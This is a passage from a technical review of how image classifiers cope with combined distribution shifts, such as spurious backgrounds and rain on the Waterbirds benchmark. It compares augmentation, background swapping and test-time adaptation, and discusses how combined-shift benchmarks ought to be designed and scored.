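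On the toys, the baseline accuracy without either shift is unknown, but the wrong labels limit it to about 95%. At that limit, CACM's interaction is +1.3 points, and a lower baseline would make it larger. ERM's interaction is negative for any baseline above 80.1%. The toy result is less certain than the one on the digits, because 1.3 points is within the error of three seeds.

This pattern is consistent with ERM losing little extra accuracy partly because it had little left to lose. Once a network stops relying on colour, rotation can have its full effect. That explains most of the 16 points CACM loses when rotation is added to the colour shift, but not the last few. A possible reason for the remaining loss is that Kaur and colleagues used a single weight for both penalties on the digits and toys, so the best weight for colour may not have suited the combination.

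### Augmentation and pretraining

Augmentation trains a network on randomly altered copies of its images, for example with changed colours or a slight rotation. It needs no attribute labels. Pretraining starts from a network already trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet.

Jeon and colleagues report average accuracies for several families of methods, all built on a ResNet-18, on their five controlled datasets and three real-world ones:

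| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Augmentation | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Methods against spurious correlations | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| Worst-group methods | 61.6% | 78.5% | 44.3% | 63.3% |
| Single-domain generalization | 63.2% | 80.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |
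| IRM and related methods | 60.5% | 81.0% | 47.6% | 63.9% |

On the controlled datasets, pretraining raises the plain network's accuracy by 19 points. Augmentation adds 7 points to a network trained from scratch but only 2 to a pretrained one. The methods designed for spurious correlations help a network trained from scratch and hurt a pretrained one.

These averages don't show which methods cope with a combination, because they pool single and combined shifts. Most pretrained methods beat the large image-and-text models that Jeon and colleagues tested without further training in settings without a spurious correlation, but most did worse than those models in settings with one. Part of augmentation's benefit is simply better training, since it also raised accuracy when there was no shift.

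The choice of attributes may also favour augmentation. Colour is one of the attributes that shift in two of the controlled datasets, dSprites and Shapes3D, and random colour changes would directly weaken a link between colour and label. They would do less to weaken a link between waterbirds and lakes.

ImageNet pretraining isn't enough to cope with both shifts in Waterbirds. Kaur and colleagues started all their networks from ImageNet weights, and ERM still lost 29 points when they added weather to the images.

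### Learned weather effects, applied in sequence

Ordinary augmentation applies alterations programmed by hand, whereas Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, learn an alteration from examples. They train a second network on unlabelled images from two conditions, such as clear and snowy streets, to convert an image from one condition to the other. Its output is $G(x,\delta)$, where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is a small set of random numbers that varies the result.

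For two simultaneous changes, they learn the effects separately and apply one after the other:

$$G(x,\delta)=G_1(G_2(x,\delta),\delta).$$

The classifier then trains on the original images and three altered copies of each. Neither ERM nor this method sees a real image with both changes before the test. Robey and colleagues tried five pairs of changes, two of them on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

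| Images | Changes at test time | ERM | With learned effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Brighter, higher contrast | 54.9% | 67.2% |
| SVHN | Brighter, lower contrast | 13.6% | 49.9% |
| ImageNet | Brighter, snow | 53.3% | 58.3% |
| ImageNet | Brighter, fog | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| ImageNet | Lower contrast, fog | 8.4% | 23.2% |

The learned effects improved accuracy in all five tests, by 5 to 36 points. But both changes in each pair were independent of the label, so the networks had no spurious correlation to rely on.

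Two of Robey and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the examples needn't match the test exactly. In one, they learned effects from ten ImageNet classes and applied them to fifty others, and accuracy on snowy images rose from 20.9% to 31.1%. In the other, they learned from light snow on street signs and tested in a blizzard. Accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 60.9% for ERM, even though ERM had trained on labelled images of the light snow.

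For weather Waterbirds, the second network might be able to learn the effect of rain from rainy photographs without any birds. But if the rainy photographs showed more lakes than the dry ones, the network could learn to add water along with the rain, which would give the altered copies a new false cue. Robey and colleagues also found, by saving their second network at several stages of its training, that the later, more realistic versions produced more accurate classifiers.

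### Swapping the background

Background swapping attacks the spurious correlation directly, by placing the same bird in front of many scenes. Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, does this in three steps:

1. A small network learns to separate objects from backgrounds, using 287 Waterbirds images in which someone has marked the patches that contain the bird.
2. A generator fills the hole that the bird leaves in each background.
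3. During training, the program pastes each bird onto a randomly chosen background, often after resizing, moving or rotating it.

The method doesn't need background labels. It picks a class at random and takes the background from an image of that class. Since most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds on land, this gives a roughly even mix of scenery for both kinds of bird.

AutoBackSwap works even when the training set has no conflicting images. In that setting its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was about 92%, compared with 79.1% for an earlier method that needs an outline of every bird. The quality of the filled-in backgrounds mattered little, and scrambling their pixels often worked nearly as well.

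None of the three benchmarks in Roder and Schweighofer's main experiments adds rain, blur or another corruption. In the two-cue model, ignoring the background raises accuracy on conflicting images in the rain from 50% to 84.1%. Swapping backgrounds could therefore help under the combined shift, even though it doesn't make a blurred bird clearer. Applying a learned rain effect to the swapped images would also address the blur, without requiring background or weather labels.

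Roder and Schweighofer also tested three large pretrained models on Waterbirds without training them on it. CLIP scored 31.5% on the worst group, and SAM 3, a model that outlines objects, scored 38.0%. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a multimodal model, scored 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background. These results are some evidence against Hosseini and colleagues' view that Waterbirds is too easy for multimodal models.

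### Why adapting to the test images can backfire

Test-time adaptation continues to adjust a trained network as unlabelled test images arrive. Many of these methods reduce the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives class $i$. With two classes, probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 99% and 1% have an entropy of 0.06. The methods usually adjust only the normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal features.

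Rescaling a model's internal features at test time can help when all the test images share a corruption. Blur, for example, changes the typical size of many features, and rescaling can undo part of that change. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested this on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C in *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*. Tent, a method that minimizes entropy, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy at the highest severity from 18.0% to 43.1%.

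On the original Waterbirds, Tent lowered worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 54.1%. Average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, so the average alone would not have revealed the drop in the worst group.

Minimizing entropy makes the network more confident in whatever answer it has already given. If the network mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the update strengthens the cue that supported the mistake, which is the background. For a linear classifier with classes +1 and −1, Lee and colleagues prove that an image reduces the gap between the average scores of the two classes if

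$$\hat y\,v(x)\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)<0.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class, $v(x)$ lists the image's features, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average features of the two classes in the test data.

Suppose the only features are the bird and the background, coded as +1 for waterbird or water and −1 for landbird or land. With balanced backgrounds, $\mu_+-\mu_-$ is $(2,0)$. For a waterbird on land that the network classifies as a landbird, $\hat y\,v(x)$ is $(-1,1)$. The dot product of these vectors is −2, so the image is harmful. The update lowers the weight on the bird feature and raises the weight on the background feature.

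Correct answers push the weights the other way on conflicting images, so the overall effect depends on how many of these the network gets right. Let $m$ be its accuracy on matching images and $r$ its accuracy on conflicting ones. If the two kinds are equally common and every image counts equally, the average push is

$$m+r-1\ \text{ for the bird},\qquad m-r\ \text{ for the background}.$$

Adaptation strengthens the background cue more than the bird cue when $r$, the accuracy on conflicting images, is below 50%. ERM's worst-group accuracy falls from 66.0% to 37.0% when weather is added. If $r$ fell the same way, adaptation would go from mainly strengthening the bird cue to mainly strengthening the background shortcut, even though it is meant to help with corruption such as rain.

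The real threshold may be higher than 50%, since Tent did harm on Waterbirds starting from 64.9%. One reason may be that confident mistakes are common. Lee and colleagues found that, in the worst group, accuracy was lowest among the quarter of images with the lowest entropy, which are the ones the model classifies most confidently. Methods that adapt only to confident predictions would select those images.

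Lee and colleagues' own method, DeYO (Destroy Your Object), adds a second check. It cuts each image into patches, shuffles them and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. A large fall suggests the prediction depended on the object's shape. DeYO adapts only to images with both low entropy and a large fall. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 73.9% and accuracy on ImageNet-C to 48.6%.

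Success on both of these separate tests doesn't guarantee success on images of birds in the rain. If blur already hides the bird's shape, shuffling the patches will change the prediction less, so DeYO may reject many of the images it needs to adapt to the rain.

### Newer methods and mixed test streams

Later methods handle test streams that contain several kinds of shift. MoETTA (Fan et al.) keeps several sets of normalization parameters and learns to choose one for each image.

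They tested the method on potpourri, a benchmark that combines ImageNet-C with artistic renditions, sketches, and natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong. It raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 54.2% without adaptation to 65.1%, compared with 63.0% for the best earlier method. Potpourri mixes images with different shifts instead of applying several shifts to the same image, and it doesn't add a corruption to images with a known misleading background. Choosing parameters for each image wouldn't obviously help on weather Waterbirds, where every test image has the same kind of rain.

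In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) question whether low entropy identifies a good solution. They ran DeYO five times on images with severe zoom blur, one image at a time, changing only the random seed between runs. The final entropy was nearly the same in every run, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

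Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies of the normalization parameters at once, add a penalty that keeps the copies different, and average their predictions. This improved accuracy by 3 to 4% on mixed shifts, which in their experiments are mixtures of corruptions. They test spurious correlations separately, on Waterbirds and coloured digits. Averaging should make the result depend less on the random seed, but it would not correct a mistake that all the copies share, such as relying on the background whenever rain hides the bird.

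## How should a combined-shift test be designed and scored?

To find out whether two shifts make each other worse, an experimenter has to test the same trained network in four conditions: with neither shift, with each shift alone and with both. Weather Waterbirds lacks the weather-only condition, but its images are composites, so all four are easy to make:

1. Train a network on the usual skewed backgrounds and the training weather, and fix every setting before looking at any test result.
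2. Paste each test bird onto one land scene and one water scene, at the same size and position.
3. Make two versions of each picture, one with the training weather and one with rain, after shrinking it to the network's input size.
4. Run the network on all four pictures of each bird.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with new random seeds.

Showing each of the 5,794 test birds in all four conditions would give 23,176 pictures. A bird that is hard to recognise tends to lower all four scores, so much of its effect cancels when the scores are compared. The UrbanCars dataset, introduced in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), is a precedent for controlling two attributes separately.

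### Computing the interaction

In percentage points, the interaction is $I = a_s + a_i - a_c - B$, as before, with $B$ for neither shift, $a_s$ for the spurious correlation, $a_i$ for the independent shift and $a_c$ for both. In log-odds it is

$$I_{\text{log}} = L(a_s)+L(a_i)-L(a_c)-L(B),\qquad L(a)=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The two can have opposite signs. Suppose a network has these accuracies:

| Weather | Matching scenery | Conflicting scenery |
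|---|---|---|
| Training weather | 99% | 90% |
| Rain | 96% | 75% |

Rain lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points on matching scenery (from 99% to 96%) and by 15 points on conflicting scenery (from 90% to 75%), so the interaction is +12 points. In log-odds, the interaction is −0.32, because rain divides the odds of a right answer by about four on matching scenery (from 99:1 to 24:1) but only by three on conflicting scenery (from 9:1 to 3:1).

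Accuracy losses in percentage points show how many extra mistakes the classifier makes, which matters to its users. Log-odds are closer to the evidence inside the network. If a network adds up its cues and rain removes a fixed amount of evidence, the effects of rain and of changing the spurious correlation roughly add in log-odds, even if they interact strongly in percentage points. An experimenter should therefore report both measures and say beforehand which one answers the question being tested.

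Log-odds are also less precise near 100%, where a few birds can change the result substantially. If each of the four accuracies came from a separate sample of 642 birds, the standard error would be about 2.3 points for the +12-point interaction and 0.47 for the −0.32 log-odds interaction. The first would be well established, but the second could easily be chance.

Variation between training runs also adds uncertainty. Kaur and colleagues report a standard error over three seeds of 1.1 points for ERM on weather Waterbirds, but 7.8 points in their additional experiment with four domains. If the interaction had a standard deviation of 5 points across networks, its standard error would be 2.9 points with three seeds and 1.6 points with ten.

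The size of the interaction also depends on the share of conflicting backgrounds. The +12 compares backgrounds that always match with backgrounds that always conflict. In Waterbirds, 5% of backgrounds conflict in training and 50% at test time. With those proportions, the same predictions give an interaction of 5.4 points.

To measure how visible the birds are in the rain, the experimenter still needs a second network trained on balanced backgrounds, and can test it on the same four sets.

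### What the validation images give away

Kaur and colleagues write that their validation images follow the test distribution, which suggests that the Waterbirds validation images had rain. But they mention only training and test images when they describe the weather effects, so it is unclear whether the validation images had rain.

Either way, the validation set included part of the shift, because even the original one has balanced backgrounds. A network that relies on the background scores badly on these images, so the search tends to discard it. If the images also had rain, the search could favour networks that happen to cope with blur.

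On Waterbirds, Kaur and colleagues also used early stopping, keeping the version of each network from the epoch with the best validation score. For the digits and toys, they trained every network for a fixed number of steps to limit access to the test domain, because early stopping checks the validation images repeatedly during a run rather than once at the end.

Tuning on test-like images also complicates the comparison between columns. If one network was tuned on dry images and the other on rainy ones, the drop in score from dry to rainy reflects the difference in tuning as well as the rain. Testing one fixed network in all four conditions avoids this.

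The strictest alternative is to tune only on images that resemble the training data, as *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) did with pictures of dogs on misleading backgrounds. But accuracy on such images does little to show which network will cope with the shift. All six methods scored 98 to 99% on data like the training set, while their test accuracies on the easiest version ranged from 68.7% to 84.2% with a ResNet-18. A compromise for Waterbirds would be to tune on balanced backgrounds in fog and save the rain for the test. The tuning images would then show that the background no longer predicts the type of bird, but not what the test weather looks like.

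### Which groups to score

Scoring by background and label alone works for weather Waterbirds, but in a test set with both dry and rainy images it can hide how much accuracy drops when both shifts occur together. If a network correctly classified 66% of dry waterbirds on land and 37% of rainy ones, and the two were equally common, the group's score would be 51.5%. Grouping by weather as well would show the 37% separately.

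Using more groups also lowers the worst-group score by chance. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 70% on every group. With four groups of 642 images, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 68.1%. Splitting each group in half would lower that average to about 66.4%.

Worst-group accuracy is also awkward to use in the interaction formula, because the worst group can change between conditions. If the worst group is waterbirds on land in dry weather but landbirds on water in the rain, the formula compares accuracy on two different groups. It is safer to compute the interaction separately for each class and report worst-group accuracy alongside it.

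### One strength of rain or several

Weather Waterbirds has only one strength of rain, and a ranking of methods at one strength may not hold at another. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, trained networks on clean digits and digits with slight random noise, then tested them at ten noise levels. With a small network, three of the methods had these accuracies:

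| Method | Noise level 4 | Noise level 5 | Noise level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| CAD, a domain generalization method | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |

CAD is slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4 but more than 10 points behind at level 6. The 5-point gap at level 5 is less certain, given the spread between models. The figures come from the three models per method that scored best at level 4, which probably inflates the level 4 scores. The order also changes with a ResNet-50, where ERM beats Mixup at all three levels.

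Testing only a strong version of a change can miss failures on milder versions. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on clean and strongly rotated digits could do worse on slightly rotated digits than networks trained without any rotated digits.

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on generated images with 14 kinds of change, including rain, snow and fog, at five strengths. The clearest change in ranking came with painting style, where a standard vision transformer beat the other architectures at a low strength but did worse than them at a high one. With snow, failures built up gradually. These results support testing a range of strengths, but are weaker evidence that rain in particular would change the ranking of methods.

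In a combined shift, the strength of a change such as rain can determine whether the interaction is positive or negative. The network with 99% accuracy on matching scenery and 90% on conflicting scenery has a gap of 9 points. If rain hid the birds completely but left the scenery clear, the network might get every matching image right and every conflicting one wrong. The gap would then be 100 points, an interaction of +91. If heavier rain hid the scenery too and the network guessed, both accuracies would be 50%, leaving no gap and an interaction of −9 points.

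### Does rain hide both kinds of bird equally?

According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), synthetic corruption benchmarks set severity through parameters and apply it uniformly across images. But the same setting doesn't damage every image equally. For example, a 7-by-7-pixel blur spans 3.5% of the width of a bird 200 pixels wide, but 14% of the width of one 50 pixels wide.

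The same rain can lower accuracy more on one class than the other if that class has smaller birds. Suppose rain lowers accuracy by 20 points on small birds and 5 points on large ones, and that 80% of landbirds but only 20% of waterbirds are small. Accuracy then falls by 17 points on landbirds and 8 points on waterbirds.

The rain is still an independent shift by definition, because it is equally common for both labels, but how much of the bird remains visible depends on the label. If the training set included rain, a network could learn a new shortcut, that an unrecognisable smudge is usually a landbird. This can't happen in Weather Waterbirds, because no training image contains rain, but darkening could have a similar effect if one class has darker plumage.

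The relevant factor is the bird's size in the picture, which depends on the photographer's framing as well as the species. The outlines that come with the CUB photographs make it easy to measure.

*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, sets the strength of its corruptions relative to the typical spacing between heads in each image. A Waterbirds test could similarly blur each image in proportion to the bird's width. But if waterbirds and landbirds differ in average width, the strength of the blur would correlate with the label, and a network trained on such images could exploit that. It seems safer to use the same blur strength for all images and compare the two classes only among birds of similar size.

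### Synthetic, generated and photographed weather

Rule-based weather effects often look unconvincing. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, added rain, snow, fog and night to 40 clear-day driving photographs, using two rule-based libraries and four generative models that edit images from written instructions. Three multimodal models then checked whether each result was convincing and left the scene intact. Images from the best generative model passed about 3.6 times as often as those from the best rule-based library, across all four conditions combined.

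One of the libraries was Albumentations, whose rain effect is modelled on Automold's, so the result is probably relevant to weather Waterbirds. But Ruck and colleagues didn't check the judging models' assessments against human ones, and two of the models come from companies whose image editors were in the comparison. They also found that the leading editors matched or beat real photographs in most conditions. That comparison is uneven, because the models were given each edited image next to its original but the real photographs alone.

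More realistic rain could make a combined-shift test less useful by changing the background cue along with the weather. The judges counted wet surfaces as a sign of rain, and the generative models were instructed to include wet roads. On Waterbirds, a realistic edit might add puddles to a forest floor, making a land background look more like water. Automold's rain is crude, but it can't change the background in this way.

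In photographs of real weather, other things change along with the weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a dataset with photographs of objects in unusual weather, and tested it on those photographs and on generated versions. Accuracy on the generated images stayed near 95% when the weather effect was weak and began to fall as it grew stronger, most of all in fog, but it was always higher than on the photographs. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other differences in the photographs, such as image quality and size, though the generated weather may also have been too mild.

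A compromise is to simulate the weather and calibrate it against photographs. *CrowdCC* requires each strength of simulated rain and snow to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather images on selected statistics. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) adds rain to street scenes at ten intensities and asks people to rate the realism of its effects. Neither check shows that a method that works on simulated rain will also work on real rain, and *CrowdCC* acknowledges this limit of its own check.

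*Failure or Drift?* (2026), which tests programs that track a camera's position from its images, uses a more relevant criterion. Synthetic and real conditions must cause similar failures, and the methods must rank in the same order under both, but the errors can differ in size. For Waterbirds, this would mean collecting a modest set of photographs of birds in real rain, on both kinds of background, and checking whether the methods keep their order.

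### Generating the whole scene

Lynch and colleagues made *Spawrious* by generating complete scenes with Stable Diffusion, a program that turns text into images, rather than pasting objects onto backgrounds. The dataset contains 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, including jungle, snow and beach. A second program captioned every picture, and the researchers kept only those whose captions mentioned the important parts, such as a dog.

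In the simpler versions, each breed has its own background in 97% of its pictures in one training domain and 87% in the other. At test time, each breed appears on a different background, usually one that belonged to another breed in training. In the other versions, each pair of breeds shares two backgrounds during training, and the two pairs swap backgrounds at test time.

Each kind comes in easy, medium and hard versions, which Lynch and colleagues ranked by how badly ERM did. The ranking doesn't fully carry over to a larger network. In the versions with swapped pairs, ERM's accuracy with a ResNet-18 was 72.5% on easy, 51.4% on medium and 47.0% on hard. With a ResNet-50, accuracy was lowest on the medium version, at 53.1%, compared with 58.7% on the hard one.

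The weather in the text prompts also varies at random and is sometimes rainy or foggy. Lynch and colleagues don't use this variation to create a shift, but reserving the rainy prompts for the test set would produce a combined shift. However, a new prompt generally produces a different dog, so the four conditions wouldn't contain the same animals.

*CNS-Bench* comes closer to that. It keeps the generator's random starting point and leaves the early steps of generation unchanged, so the layout stays similar as the weather gradually strengthens. A filter removes images that no longer show the right object, though human viewers found that about 1% of the remaining images still didn't show it. Telling two dog breeds apart depends on finer details, so a combined test would need a stricter check.

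### Do the benchmarks agree with each other?

Even a carefully built benchmark may rank methods differently from other benchmarks. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared the worst-group accuracies that *Change is Hard* reports for the same methods on several datasets. Scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a collection of photographed objects in different surroundings. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. The scores had a similar spread on both datasets, so the disagreement doesn't arise because one dataset is too easy to reveal differences between methods.

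Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. They measure the third with a number $K$, which says how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group}\mid\text{images, reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group}\mid\text{images, ERM model})}$$

The reweighted model gives small groups more weight in training, which discourages it from using the shortcut. If it explains the worst group much better than ERM does, $K$ is high. The table compares Waterbirds with ImageNetBG, which consists of the original images of ImageNet-9:

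| Requirement | Measure | Waterbirds | ImageNetBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM does much worse on some groups | Standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups | 12.65 | 0.65 |
| The test separates the methods | Standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods | 5.31 | 2.16 |
| The test agrees most with similar tests | How fast agreement falls as the difference in $K$ grows | 0.41 | 0.03 |

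Waterbirds meets all three requirements, while ImageNetBG meets none. $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so the two datasets seem to measure different things, and their disagreement may not mean that either is flawed. Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method by its results on the valid benchmark with the closest $K$. That choice was best or tied for best on five of eight datasets, though mostly by small margins.

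Kaur and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the second requirement for the combined shift. Across the 15 existing methods, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy is 5.0 points on the original Waterbirds and 8.6 with weather. The typical standard error of a single score is about 4 points in both cases, so most of the spread on the original dataset could be noise, while weather separates the methods more clearly. Among these methods, DANN scored highest on the original dataset at 78.5%, followed by C-MMD at 77.0% and Mixup at 74.2%. Mixup led only with weather, not on the original dataset as stated earlier.

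Weather may also change what the benchmark measures. $K$ rose when Bell and colleagues added noise to the birds in Waterbirds and fell when they added it to the backgrounds. Rain affects both, so it could raise or lower $K$.

Meeting the third requirement takes a second, similar benchmark. Bell and colleagues built one for the original Waterbirds, called Citybirds, by pasting the same birds onto urban and rural scenes. It has the same $K$ of 1.32. Adding the same darkness and rain to Citybirds would give weather Waterbirds a close counterpart. If the methods ranked very differently on the two, neither ranking would be a good guide to how methods cope with combined shifts in general.
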